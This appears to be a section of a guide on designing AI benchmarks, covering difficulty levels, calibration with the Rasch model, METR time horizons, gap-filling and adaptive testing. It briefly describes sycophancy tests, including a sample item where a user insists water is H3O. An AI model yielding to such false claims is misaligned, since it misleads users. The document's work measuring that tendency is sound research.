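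## Building levels of difficulty into the questions

Graded questions repeat one task at several levels of difficulty. To write them, a builder picks a quantity that should make the task harder as it grows, such as the number of steps, objects or constraints, the length of a document, or the time a skilled person would need. A program then generates questions at each level, and a solver program works out the correct answers. New questions take almost no work to produce, and the builder can add a higher level when models pass the old ones. The main risk is a bug in the solver, which can produce wrong answers throughout a level.

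A test writer can extend the notice-period question into four levels. Suppose a contract ends on 1 March 2028, and any deadline that falls on a weekend moves to the Friday before. Each level adds a deadline that depends on the previous one.

| Level | The question asks for the deadline for… | Key |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | giving notice, 30 days before the contract ends | Monday 31 January 2028 |
| 2 | posting the letter, 15 days before the notice deadline | Friday 14 January 2028 |
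| 3 | board approval, 40 days before the posting deadline | Friday 3 December 2027 |
| 4 | the lawyer's draft, 20 days before the approval deadline | Friday 12 November 2027 |

Without the weekend rule, level 4 would be barely harder than level 1, because a model could add up the four periods and count back 105 days in one step. Under the rule, this shortcut gives the wrong date, 17 November. The shortcut still works at level 2, where only the last deadline falls on a weekend.

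### From parameters to a solved puzzle

Lin, Le Bras and colleagues (2025), in *ZebraLogic*, generated 1,000 logic puzzles about a row of houses. Each house has one value for every attribute, such as its occupant's name, drink and hobby, and no two houses share a value. The model gets a list of clues and has to fill in the whole grid correctly. The generator works as follows:

1. Choose the number of houses, N, and the number of attributes, M, each from two to six.
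2. Fill in the grid at random. This grid is the answer key.
3. List all the clues of certain types that are true of the grid.
4. Pick a clue at random and remove it if a solver confirms that the remaining clues still allow only one solution.
5. Repeat until every remaining clue is necessary.

One published puzzle has three houses and three attributes. The names are Eric, Peter and Arnold, the drinks are milk, water and tea, and the hobbies are photography, cooking and gardening. It has six clues:

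- Arnold is not in the first house.
- Eric drinks milk.
- The photographer is not in the first house.
- The cook lives directly to the left of the milk drinker.
- Arnold drinks water.
- The milk drinker is not in the second house.

The milk drinker has a neighbour on the left, so he can't live in the first house, and the last clue rules out the second. Eric, who drinks milk, is therefore in the third house, and the cook is in the second. Arnold can't be in the first house, so he is the cook in the second and drinks water. Peter lives in the first house and drinks tea. The photographer isn't in the first house, so Eric is the photographer and Peter is the gardener. Without the last clue, the milk drinker could also live in the second house and the puzzle would have several solutions, so the generator keeps that clue.

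Before any clues, there are (N!)^M ways to fill in the grid. That is 216 for this puzzle and about 1.4 × 10¹⁷ for six houses and six attributes. Lin and colleagues sorted the puzzles into four groups by this number:

| Model | Under 10³ | 10³ to 10⁶ | 10⁶ to 10¹⁰ | 10¹⁰ or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 97.2% | 92.1% | 78.0% | 42.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 98.4% | 95.7% | 73.5% | 28.5% |
| o1-mini | 87.5% | 76.8% | 39.0% | 12.0% |
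| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.7% | 28.9% | 4.0% | 1.0% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 81.3% | 22.5% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 58.8% | 4.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Different levels of difficulty separate different models. The smallest puzzles separate Llama from GPT-4o mini, and the largest separate o1 from DeepSeek-R1, but neither size separates both pairs. o1 leads DeepSeek-R1 by 2.3 points over all 1,000 puzzles and by 14 points on the largest. Extra attempts may explain part of that lead, because the researchers ran o1 three times and took the best result.

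These models date from 2024 and early 2025. Current ones are much stronger, so even the largest of these puzzles may now be too easy to separate the best models. A builder can generate bigger grids, but some attributes will then need longer lists of values.

Puzzles of the same size can also differ in difficulty. To measure this, Lin and colleagues counted how often Z3, a standard solver, ran into a contradiction and had to backtrack, averaged over 32 runs. Puzzles where Z3 hit no contradictions usually need only straightforward deduction. Most of the models did poorly when the average was above 20. A builder can use such a count to sort puzzles within a level by difficulty.

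### How small differences grow with length

Suppose one model gets each step of a task right 98% of the time and another 99%. If errors are independent and a single error spoils the answer, a model with step accuracy p solves an n-step task with probability pⁿ. The last column shows the number of items needed for the expected gap between the two models' scores to reach 1.96 standard errors.

| Steps | Model at 98% per step | Model at 99% per step | Gap in points | Items needed |
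|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.0% | 99.0% | 1.0 | about 1,130 |
| 10 | 81.7% | 90.4% | 8.7 | about 120 |
| 50 | 36.4% | 60.5% | 24.1 | about 30 |
| 100 | 13.3% | 36.6% | 23.3 | about 25 |
| 500 | 0.004% | 0.7% | 0.7 | about 590 |

At 500 steps, both models score close to zero. The gap between their scores is largest at 69 steps, where they score about 25% and 50%. The last count is rough because the formula works poorly when nearly every answer is wrong.

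Using longer tasks reduces the number of questions but not the total work. Thirty tasks of 50 steps contain 1,500 steps, while 1,130 single-step questions would separate the models equally well. If errors really were independent, a builder could learn as much from single steps. Long tasks are worth the extra work mainly because models may behave differently in them.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) uses the same formula to show that small gains in step accuracy greatly increase the length of the tasks a model can finish. A model with 98% accuracy per step has an even chance of finishing a task of 34 steps. With 99% accuracy, it has the same chance at 69 steps, and with 99.9%, at 693. A test builder can cover this range with few levels by doubling the number of steps from one level to the next.

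However, the paper finds that real models' step accuracy isn't constant and that they may correct their own mistakes. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) describes experiments in which earlier errors made later ones more likely in models that answer without extended reasoning. Qwen3's accuracy in thinking mode stayed fairly stable up to turn 100. The formula is therefore useful mainly for planning the levels.

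### When a bigger puzzle is not a harder one

A dispute in 2025 showed how graded puzzles can mislead. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025), a paper from Apple, tested reasoning models on four puzzles of adjustable size. In Tower of Hanoi, the model moves a stack of disks to another peg, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another agent unless their own agent is present. The other two puzzles involve swapping checkers and restacking blocks.

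Beyond a certain puzzle size, every model's accuracy collapsed to near zero. As the puzzles approached that size, the models wrote less reasoning, although they had room for more. Giving them the solution algorithm for Tower of Hanoi or the checkers puzzle didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had fundamental limits in reasoning.

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied that the researchers had counted models as failing river crossings that have no solution, namely those with six or more pairs and a boat for three. Lawsen also pointed out that the models could write only 64,000 tokens (word fragments), while the solution for 13 disks takes about 82,000, at about ten tokens per move. When Lawsen asked for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, several models did very well in a small number of trials. That is weak evidence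 about the original task, because writing a famous algorithm is a different skill from carrying out 32,767 moves without a mistake.

Shojaee and colleagues then removed the impossible crossings and the Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks. They replied that the collapse started at seven or eight disks, well within the output limit. With eight disks, they said, the first error typically came around move 40 of 255. In River Crossing, most models had already collapsed at three pairs, which takes only 11 moves.

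Later reruns supported parts of both positions. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro solve Tower of Hanoi a few moves at a time, so each answer was short. It still failed consistently with about eight disks or more. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) asked for whole solutions with up to eight disks, and no answer reached the 30,000-token limit. So output limits can't explain the failures at eight disks.

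The River Crossing results changed considerably once every puzzle had a solution. Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably solved the puzzle with 100 pairs and a boat that holds four people, but struggled with four or five pairs and a boat that holds three. In a four-person boat, two pairs can cross and one pair can row back, repeatedly, so every actor stays with their own agent. One hundred pairs need 197 crossings, but they all follow this pattern, so adding pairs makes the solution longer but no harder to find.

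An accumulation of small errors, rather than a failure of reasoning, may also explain the collapse in Tower of Hanoi. If a model gets 99% of moves right and errors are independent, it solves 73% of puzzles with five disks, 28% with seven, 8% with eight and 0.6% with nine. Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, so a steady error rate looks like a sudden collapse when plotted against the number of disks. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tested this by keeping the puzzle at ten disks and varying how many moves the model had to write. Accuracy collapsed again, and the results fitted an accumulation of small random errors.

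A constant error rate doesn't fully explain the results, though. In the Apple experiments, Claude 3.7 Sonnet got past move 100 with 10 disks but failed before move 50 with 12. The larger puzzle seems to have made each move harder, although a comparison of two sizes is weak evidence.

Test builders can avoid most of this confusion. They can use a solver to confirm that every item has a solution, and estimate the length of the longest answer to decide how much output to allow. They should record answers that hit the limit separately from wrong ones. They should also record the first wrong step in each answer. If a model makes its first error earlier in larger puzzles, the steps themselves are harder for it, and the number of steps doesn't fully explain its failures.

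### Human time as a measure of difficulty

Counting steps works within one type of puzzle, but it can't be used to compare the difficulty of fixing a bug with that of training a classifier. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, instead measures difficulty by how long each task takes a skilled person. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) defined a model's 50% time horizon as how long people take on tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. For OpenAI's o3, this was about 110 minutes.

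In the procedure described in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, professionals with an average of about five years' experience attempt the tasks, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times for each task, then fits a curve that relates a model's chance of success to human time. According to Nguyen and Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), METR had no valid timings for 29% of the 228 tasks in the suite it used until recently, and used an expert's value instead.

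The arithmetic of repeated steps also applies when task length is measured by how long a human would take. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) considers whether a model has a constant chance of failing in each minute of that time. If so, the tasks it completes 80% of the time should be about 32% as long as those it completes 50% of the time. METR's estimates of these lengths for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, as quoted in *The Ineliminable Anchor*, were about 20 and 55 minutes, a ratio of 36%.

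The time a person needs to complete a task is a rough guide to how difficult that individual task is for a model. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A test builder who selected two-hour tasks to match GPT-5's level would get many that it always passes or always fails.

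Nguyen and Fithian analysed the results of 26 models and found that the time people need for a task predicts its difficulty for models well overall, but hardly at all for tasks that take between 2 and 30 minutes. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Repeating a run also adds less information than one might expect, because a model got the same result on every run of a task in 83% of cases, compared with the 60% that independent runs would produce.

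The scale also varies between types of work. In a January 2026 note on its limitations, METR reports that horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software tasks, partly because models perceived the screen poorly. It also cites an OpenAI benchmark of freelance software jobs, in which a job's price, a plausible stand-in for human time, didn't correlate with a model's success.

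METR has struggled to keep enough long tasks in the suite. The essay *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 tasks lay in the one-to-four-hour range that mattered most in 2025, and that their topics are public. In January 2026, METR raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. That was still too few for Claude Opus 4.6, which solved some of the hardest tasks. Understanding AI reports that the confidence interval for the model's time horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours. In March, METR corrected a modelling mistake, which lowered some recent models' horizons by up to 20% and changed older models' horizons less. By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

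Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe the new measurements METR released in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer tasks, whose human completion times are estimated, and more open-ended ones. In one open-ended task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the results useful.

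Timing people on week-long tasks is expensive. *BRIDGE* (2026) instead estimates human times from model performance, after calibrating its difficulty scale on tasks with known times. This could be a cheaper way to label a new benchmark with human times. But the estimates can't serve as independent evidence that human time explains model performance, because they come from that performance.

### Asking a model how hard a question is

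Having a model label each question as easy, medium or hard would be cheaper still. In their July 2026 study, Wang and colleagues tested this on multiple-choice reading and writing questions, already labelled by difficulty, from a college admission test. They measured agreement between the model's labels and the existing ones with a weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance level, and penalises confusing easy with hard more than confusing neighbouring levels.

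GPT-4.1 did best of the models prompted without examples, with a kappa of 0.578 and 62% of labels correct when its temperature, the setting that controls randomness, was zero. At the default temperature, its kappa fell to 0.447. ConvBERT, a much smaller language model that the researchers trained on labelled questions, reached a kappa of 0.625.

More capable models were worse at labelling difficulty. GPT-5.4 labelled 57% of the hard questions easy, 38% medium and only about 5% hard. It also labelled 92% of the medium questions easy. In a separate comparison, telling models to answer as a weak student raised GPT-5's kappa from 0.136 to 0.433 but lowered the scores of several other models.

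These labels describe difficulty for students, so GPT-5.4's judgment that most of the questions are easy may be accurate for a model like itself. A test for AI models needs labels for how hard the questions are for those models, and the study doesn't show whether a model can predict that.

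## Measuring difficulty and adding questions where they are missing

Calibration measures difficulty directly from a panel's answers. It also shows where on the scale the set has too few items, so the builder can write more there.

### From a table of answers to a scale

Calibration takes five steps:

1. Choose a panel of models whose abilities span the range of interest.
2. Run every model on every item several times.
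3. Fit the Rasch model to the results.
4. Check that the fitted values reproduce the observed pass rates.
5. Place each new item by estimating its difficulty alone, with the models' abilities held fixed.

The panel has to be varied because a builder can estimate an item's difficulty only from models that sometimes pass it and sometimes fail it. If every model always passes, the builder learns only that the item is too easy for the whole panel. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, divided a public leaderboard into ten tiers of equal width, picked one model at random from each, and added one from the top and one from the bottom. The resulting 12 open models range from 1.7 billion to 397 billion parameters. Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, also limited each model family to three of the nine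 places in their panel, so that one family's quirks wouldn't determine the difficulty estimates.

Suppose each of three models answers the contract question 40 times with one deadline, 40 times with two linked deadlines and 40 times with four. The table gives the number of passes and, in brackets, the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the pass rate.

| Item | Small model | Medium model | Large model | Average log-odds | Difficulty |
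|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One deadline | 20 (0.00) | 29 (0.97) | 35 (1.95) | 0.97 | −0.97 |
| Two deadlines | 11 (−0.97) | 21 (0.10) | 30 (1.10) | 0.08 | −0.08 |
| Four deadlines | 4 (−2.20) | 12 (−0.85) | 19 (−0.10) | −1.05 | 1.05 |
| Ability | −1.06 | 0.07 | 0.98 | | |

Under the Rasch model, the log-odds of a correct answer equal an AI model's ability minus the question's difficulty. If the panel's average ability is set to zero, averaging the log-odds across a question's row gives its difficulty with the sign reversed. Averaging down an AI model's column gives its ability minus the average difficulty, which happens to be zero here, so the column average equals the ability.

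Wang and colleagues' software starts from a calculation of this kind and refines it by maximum likelihood. This matters because log-odds become infinite when a model passes every run or none. Sun and colleagues avoid infinite values by assuming in advance that abilities and difficulties follow a bell curve around zero. The estimated difficulty of an item that no model passes then depends heavily on that assumption.

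To check the fit, the builder puts the values back into the formula. The medium model's predicted pass rate on the four-deadline item is 27%, and its observed rate is 30%. All nine predictions are within 3 percentage points of the observed rates, while chance alone would produce errors of 5 to 8 points with 40 runs.

The builder writes a version with three deadlines, and the models pass it 7, 16 and 25 times, or 48 times in all. With the models' abilities held fixed, the best estimate of its difficulty is the value at which the expected number of passes is also 48. The expected number is about 60 at a difficulty of 0, about 36 at 1, and 48 at 0.48, so the new item falls roughly midway between the versions with two and four deadlines.

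The standard error of that estimate is 0.20. With one run per model instead of 40, it would be about 1.27, which is more than the distance between the medium and the large model. Repeated runs also show when the formula fits poorly. If it predicts a 50% pass rate and the true rate is 80%, a single answer can't reveal the discrepancy, but 40 runs would typically produce 32 passes instead of the predicted 20.

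The fit check is necessary because the Rasch estimate uses only the total number of passes. If the small model had passed the new item 25 times and the large one 7 times, the estimated difficulty would still be 0.48. A trap question that only strong models fail can therefore get an ordinary difficulty estimate, and the problem is visible only when predicted pass rates are compared with observed ones.

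*Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) describes calibrating a large benchmark in parts when it has too many items to calibrate at once. The same models answer every part, so their abilities link the parts to one scale. Exam boards can rarely do this, because few people can answer every question.

### How far to trust a small panel

Builders usually have thousands of items and only a handful of models, whereas a school exam has few questions and many students. Builders can test whether their panel of models is large enough by dropping each model in turn and re-estimating the difficulties. Sun and colleagues did this on the 21 benchmarks they ran with their own panel. On every benchmark, the new difficulties correlated with the original ones at 0.97 or higher on average, and the lowest single correlation was 0.91.

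Wang and colleagues also looked at individual items in two kinds of task: following instructions with several constraints, and resisting a user who insists on a false claim. Dropping a model barely changed the order of the items. The typical item's difficulty estimate shifted by about 0.1 units, but one in twenty shifted by 0.5 or more, and in each category at least one shifted by more than 10. In simulated data that fit the Rasch model exactly, the typical shift was only about a third as large. The order of the items is therefore much more dependable than any single item's difficulty estimate. These tests also change only one model at a time, so they don't show what would happen with a panel of models from a later generation.

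With so few AI models, the simplest formula tends to work best. On 21 of Sun and colleagues' 25 benchmarks, the Rasch model scored better than the two-parameter model on a standard criterion that penalises extra parameters. Wang and colleagues hid a tenth of the results and predicted them from the rest. In both kinds of task, the two-parameter model fitted the visible results better but predicted the hidden ones worse.

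The likelier explanation is that nine or twelve models are too few to measure each item's discrimination, not that all items discriminate equally well. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues rejected that assumption with a much larger panel.

*Every Wrong Answer Counts* (2026) gets more information from a small panel of models on multiple-choice tests by using which wrong option each model picks, not just whether it answered correctly. Five models were enough to produce useful item values. About 40 items then ranked models almost as well as calibration on the full group of models did. Earlier methods typically needed around 100 items and calibrated on thousands of models.

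### Where the questions lie

An average score weights every question equally, so when most of a benchmark's questions are easy, most of the weight falls on easy questions. Sun and colleagues define a benchmark as a distribution of weight over difficulty, where each of its n questions places 1/n of the weight at that question's difficulty. They rescale difficulty so that the easiest question is at 0 and the hardest is at 1, then compute two diagnostics.

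The first is the distance between the actual spread and a target spread. If the target is an even spread and z₁ to zₙ are the difficulties in ascending order, then:

distance = (1/n) × sum of |zᵢ − (i − ½)/n|

This is the average distance that the items would have to move along the scale to be evenly spread. The second diagnostic is the largest gap between neighbouring items:

largest gap = maximum of (zᵢ₊₁ − zᵢ)

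The three original deadline questions have rescaled difficulties of 0, 0.44 and 1. Their distance from an even spread is 0.13 and their largest gap is 0.56. Adding the three-deadline version, which has a difficulty of 0.72, reduces the distance to 0.10 and the largest gap to 0.44.

The distance limits how misleading a comparison of two models can be. Suppose one model's lead grows steadily from 0 points on the easiest items to 20 points on the hardest. Its lead on the benchmark can then differ from its lead under the target spread by at most 20 points times the distance. For MATH-500, with a distance of 0.164, the limit is 3.3 points.

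Sun and colleagues prove that an even spread of difficulty is the safest target for someone who has no idea at which difficulty two models differ. Most builders do have some idea, and for comparing two strong models, questions near their level are far more useful than an even spread, which would include many questions that both models nearly always pass.

| Benchmark | Items | Distance from even spread | Largest gap | Five largest gaps combined |
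|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceQA | 4,241 | 0.178 | 0.045 | 0.175 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 0.164 | 0.058 | 0.175 |
| HumanEval | 164 | 0.148 | 0.165 | 0.423 |
| AMC 2023 | 40 | 0.089 | 0.217 | 0.539 |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 0.077 | 0.179 | 0.502 |
| ZebraLogic | 1,000 | 0.080 | 0.027 | 0.127 |

Of the 25 benchmarks, 10 have a distance of at least 0.10, and 8 have a gap that covers at least a tenth of the range. Four of those eight are mathematics competitions with only 30 or 40 questions, so large gaps can easily arise by chance. If 30 questions had random difficulties, the largest gap would average about 0.14, and the three AIME sets have gaps of 0.12 to 0.18. Chance is a less likely explanation for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming tasks, because its largest gap is nearly five times what random difficulties would leave.

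Removing items can also make the spread of difficulty more even. Sun and colleagues removed some items from eight mathematics benchmarks where many had similar difficulty, then compared each benchmark's ranking of the 12 models with the ranking from the other seven. The average Kendall's tau rose from 0.80 to 0.85, while removing the same number of items at random left it at 0.80. On average, the rankings agreed on about 1.5 more of the 66 model pairs, and more than half of the gain came from one benchmark, Minerva-Math.

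### What a gap can hide

Gaps matter most to developers who use a benchmark to track a model during training. Sun and colleagues prove that an improvement confined to a band of difficulty no wider than the largest gap can go undetected, however often the test is run. If the band falls inside the gap, it contains no items, so the model's chance of passing each item is the same before and after the improvement. More runs only measure those unchanged chances more precisely, and no statistical test does better than one that ignores the data. If the band is wider than the largest gap, it must contain at least one item, and enough runs of that item will show the change.

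The theorem assumes that an improvement can be confined to one band of difficulty. The Rasch model rules this out, because under it a rise in ability improves the chance of success on every item. Training on one kind of problem may well produce such a local improvement, but then the formula used to measure the difficulties no longer describes the AI model.

Where the Rasch model holds, a gap in item difficulty only reduces precision. An item one unit away from an AI model's ability gives 79% of the maximum information, and an item two units away gives 42%. So a gap does little harm unless it is several units wide, and the rescaled figures don't show whether any gap is that wide.

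Rescaling also hides a lack of harder questions. Because it sets the benchmark's own easiest item to 0 and its hardest to 1, neither diagnostic can detect missing questions above that range. A test that every frontier model passes could still have a perfectly even spread of difficulty. Builders should therefore also measure gaps in units of ability and mark the target models on the same scale.

### Filling a gap by rewriting

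BenchFill, Sun and colleagues' method for adding questions, works as follows:

1. Find the largest gap and take its midpoint as the target difficulty.
2. Pick the four existing items closest to the target.
3. Have a language model rewrite each of them into four new items. Its prompt includes the target and up to 16 nearby items with their difficulties.
4. Have a second model check the new answer keys, and discard items with wrong ones.
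5. Run the panel on the remaining items and estimate their difficulties with abilities fixed.
6. Add them to the pool and repeat from step 2, until an item is within 0.01 of the target or eight rounds have passed.
7. Have at least three human experts check the chosen item.

One AIME problem asks for the expected number of regions when two perpendicular diameters and 25 random line segments divide a disk. Its difficulty was 0.750, above the target of 0.671. The rewritten problem, with one diameter and eight random chords, had a difficulty of 0.674.

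Sun and colleagues added three items to each of eight benchmarks to narrow the three largest gaps in difficulty, reducing the gaps' combined length by 33% on average. Items placed exactly at the midpoints would have reduced it by 35%. A baseline that rewrote randomly chosen items, with the same number of attempts but no feedback, reduced it by 18%. The rewriting model could control difficulty to some extent without feedback, since higher targets usually produced harder items in the first round, but feedback from calibration brought later rounds closer to the target.

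The chosen items' estimated difficulties were within 0.005 of the target on average. Their true difficulties are probably further away, because the method picks the closest of as many as 128 estimates, and each estimate has some random error. Running the panel once more on the chosen item would give an unbiased estimate. This would take few answers compared with the search, where one round on an AIME set can take 16 items × 12 models × 32 runs, or 6,144 answers.

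To test whether filling gaps in difficulty helps reveal progress, Sun and colleagues gave three models light extra training meant to improve them around one gap. On the original 30 questions of each AIME set, the gain was at most about one point and not statistically significant. Adding a single BenchFill item made the gain significant in all three cases, while adding a baseline item did so in none. The reported averages imply that the pass rate on the BenchFill item rose by about 72, 84 and 100 percentage points. This confirms that a question in the gap can detect a change the others miss. But each result rests on one question, so it can't distinguish improvement at that difficulty from improvement on that type of problem.

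Rewritten items also inherit faults from their parents, since an ambiguous phrase or an unstated assumption can survive a change of numbers. Because rewritten items become parents in later rounds, one fault can spread to many items. The human experts approved all 24 chosen items without changes, which is reassuring about the answer keys.

Similarity between a question and its rewrite is harder to remove. In one case, a puzzle about six black rooks on an 8 × 8 chessboard became one about seven black rooks on a 9 × 9 board. A model that has memorised the method for the first will probably solve the second, so the pair adds less information than two unrelated questions. Sun and colleagues released extended versions of four competition sets, in which 40% to 50% of the questions are new. Standard errors for these sets should be computed with each original question and its rewrites treated as a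 group.

### Searching for one model's boundary

BenchFill targets a point on the difficulty scale, while Dynamic Boundary Evaluation, by Wang and colleagues, looks for items that a particular model passes about half the time.

It builds each item from a plain request and up to three additions that make it harder. For instruction following, it uses 823 plain tasks and 83 types of constraint that a program can check, such as a word limit or a required format. For sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong, it uses 1,080 factual questions and 47 persuasion techniques. In one example, a user claims that the formula for water is H3O, cites a university textbook and says the model confirmed it last time. A language model judges whether the tested model keeps to the correct answer.

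The search tries a combination, estimates the target model's pass rate p, and computes a reward:

reward = 1 − 2|p − 0.5|

The reward is 1 when the model passes half the time, 0.6 at a pass rate of 30% or 70%, and 0 when it always passes or always fails. The search tries requests and additions more often if they have earned high rewards. It becomes more likely to use more additions after an item that was too easy, and fewer after one that was too hard. It stops after finding 50 suitable items, after 1,000 attempts, or after 200 attempts in a row that find nothing new.

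All nine panel models then answer each item 40 times, because a pass rate near 50% for one model doesn't place the item on a common scale. Wang and colleagues built that scale from 500 random combinations per category, keeping only those that at least one panel model passed between 20% and 80% of the time. That left 416 sycophancy items but only 183 instruction items, because nearly two thirds of the instruction items were too easy or too hard for every model.

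To save runs, they first have each model answer an item 14 times, and drop the item if every model passes all 14 or fails all 14. A model with a true pass rate of 20% would fail all 14 only 4.4% of the time, so this loses few good items. They estimate that it cut runs by 34% for instruction following but by only 3.5% for sycophancy, where few items had such extreme results.

The search generally found harder items for stronger models. The rank correlation between a model's ability and the average difficulty of the items found for it was 0.97 for both instruction following and sycophancy. Each model's own answers help determine the difficulty of its items, but without those answers the correlation was still 0.88 for instruction following and 0.97 for sycophancy.

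Single items were less predictable. For the items found, the Rasch model's predicted pass rates typically differed from the observed rates by 16 to 29 points, while chance would explain a difference of about 8. A batch of 50 such items can estimate a model's ability well, but the predicted difficulty of any one item is unreliable.

### Adaptive testing

Once items have known difficulties, a new model doesn't have to answer them all. An adaptive test starts with one item and estimates the model's ability from the answer. It then picks the unused item that is most informative at that ability level, updates the estimate from the new answer and repeats. The next item is usually harder after a correct answer and easier after a wrong one.

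The possible reduction in test length follows from the information formula. A Rasch test needs about 45 items to estimate a model's ability with a standard error of 0.3 if every item's difficulty matches that ability. It needs about 106 items if they are all two units away, and about 246 if they are all three units away.

Fluid Benchmarking, the adaptive method, uses the two-parameter model, calibrated on 102 language models from a public leaderboard. Hofmann and colleagues tested it on checkpoints saved while six models were being trained, and compared it with the share of correct answers on random items. In the table, rank error is the distance between a model's predicted rank and its actual rank on another benchmark of the same ability. Fluctuation is how much the score moves up and down between checkpoints, relative to its overall change.

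| Items | Rank error, random | Rank error, adaptive | Fluctuation, random | Fluctuation, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20.0 | 10.1 | 29.0 | 10.7 |
| 50 | 15.2 | 8.8 | 19.1 | 6.5 |
| 100 | 16.9 | 8.7 | 19.8 | 6.1 |
| 500 | 9.1 | 8.3 | 10.2 | 4.9 |

Fifty adaptively chosen items predicted ranks slightly better than 500 random ones, and ten gave nearly as steady a score. On MMLU, the adaptive test had a lower rank error and fluctuated less with a fiftieth of the items. To find out why, Hofmann and colleagues also estimated abilities from random items. Estimating abilities accounted for most of the improvement in rank error at every test size, while the choice of items accounted for most of the added steadiness except on ten-item tests.

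Adaptive selection also avoided mislabelled questions. A random set of 100 MMLU questions contained 0.75 of them on average, and an adaptive set contained 0.01. Questions with wrong answer keys tend to separate strong models from weak ones poorly, so they provide little information and the method rarely picks them.

The test can also stop once the estimate is precise enough. In one training run, the number of HellaSwag items needed to make the estimate as precise as the typical gap between neighbouring models on the leaderboard ranged from about 20 to more than 80. *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (2026) extends adaptive testing to graded scores, such as ratings of text quality, and stops testing a pair of models once their order is clear. This used 32% fewer items and cost 39% less than an adaptive test of fixed length. Part of the saving comes from testing the cheaper model in a close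 pair, since an answer from either model helps to separate them.

These savings don't account for the cost of calibration. Hofmann and colleagues could take the 102 models' results from a public leaderboard, but the builder of a new set has to pay for the panel's answers. Adaptive testing is worth that expense when many models or checkpoints will take the test. Because it gives models different items, comparing their scores depends entirely on accurate difficulty estimates.

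### Models stronger than the panel

Difficulty estimates become imprecise for items too hard for the panel's strongest model. Suppose that model has an ability of 1 and the test is meant for a new model with an ability of 5. The panel's strongest model would pass an item of difficulty 5 only 1.8% of the time, so it has a 48% chance of failing all 40 of 40 runs. For an item of difficulty 7, that chance is 91%. Zero passes is therefore a likely result for both items, even though the new model would pass the first 50% of the time and the second only 12% of the time.

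Wang and colleagues tested their method on five models from families outside the panel. On sycophancy, the panel models' abilities ranged from −2.44 to 2.18. Phi-4-reasoning-plus had an estimated ability of 3.13 when it answered all the items but 1.78 in the adaptive test, which stops when the estimate settles. The lower estimate is within the panel's range, so it did not show that the model needed harder items.

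They then searched for 50 new items at this model's boundary and had the panel answer them, which takes 18,000 answers. The estimate became 2.96 when they combined the new items with all the old ones, and 2.35 with only those from the adaptive test. The stated standard errors, 0.02 and 0.04, are far too small to explain the difference, because their calculation assumes the item difficulties are known exactly, which isn't true near the edge of the panel's range.

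On instruction following, the same procedure raised Falcon-H1R-7B from 1.38 to 1.76 or 1.99, while the highest value in the panel was 0.96. Both results confirm that the model is stronger than the panel, but they don't establish its exact position.

Wang and colleagues' panel and Sun and colleagues' own panel consist of open models weaker than today's best, so the difficulty estimates from these panels are little help in finding questions that would separate two frontier models. That requires a panel that includes models close to the targets in ability. A builder with access to only one or two such models can also run them at lower reasoning effort, which can reduce scores a great deal, to represent lower levels of ability. But versions of one model are likely to share its blind spots, so they can't fully replace different models.

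### One scale for several skills

Using a single difficulty scale means assuming that the same models are strong on every kind of item. In Wang and colleagues' panel, Mistral-Small ranked first of nine at resisting false claims but sixth at following instructions. If both kinds of item were on one scale, their difficulties would depend on how many of each the set contained. Wang and colleagues therefore calibrate each category separately. Hofmann and colleagues got better results with a separate scale for each benchmark than with one scale for all six.

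The same applies to gaps. The rewritten problem about random chords fills a gap at 0.67 on the AIME scale, but it may not measure a model's progress on number theory problems of that difficulty. A builder who cares about both subjects has to look for gaps in each, with enough items in each for the gaps to be informative.

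## Keeping only the questions that models fail

Many builders run some models on a large pool of candidate items and keep the ones that the models fail. This takes little work compared with calibrating every item on a scale, and it makes almost any pool harder. But the result depends on which models were used as the filter, and it can put those models and related ones at a disadvantage.

### Filters in use

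The simplest filter keeps a fixed number of the hardest items, which guarantees the size of the set but not its difficulty. For *ActuBench*, Schmidt (2026) had language models write 200 multiple-choice questions on actuarial science, the mathematics of insurance and pensions. Schmidt kept the 100 questions with the lowest average accuracy across the models under test. The results include 50 of these models. The kept questions were still easy. Four models answered 98 of the 100 correctly, and the easiest kept question had an average accuracy of 94.1%, so every discarded question was at least that easy.

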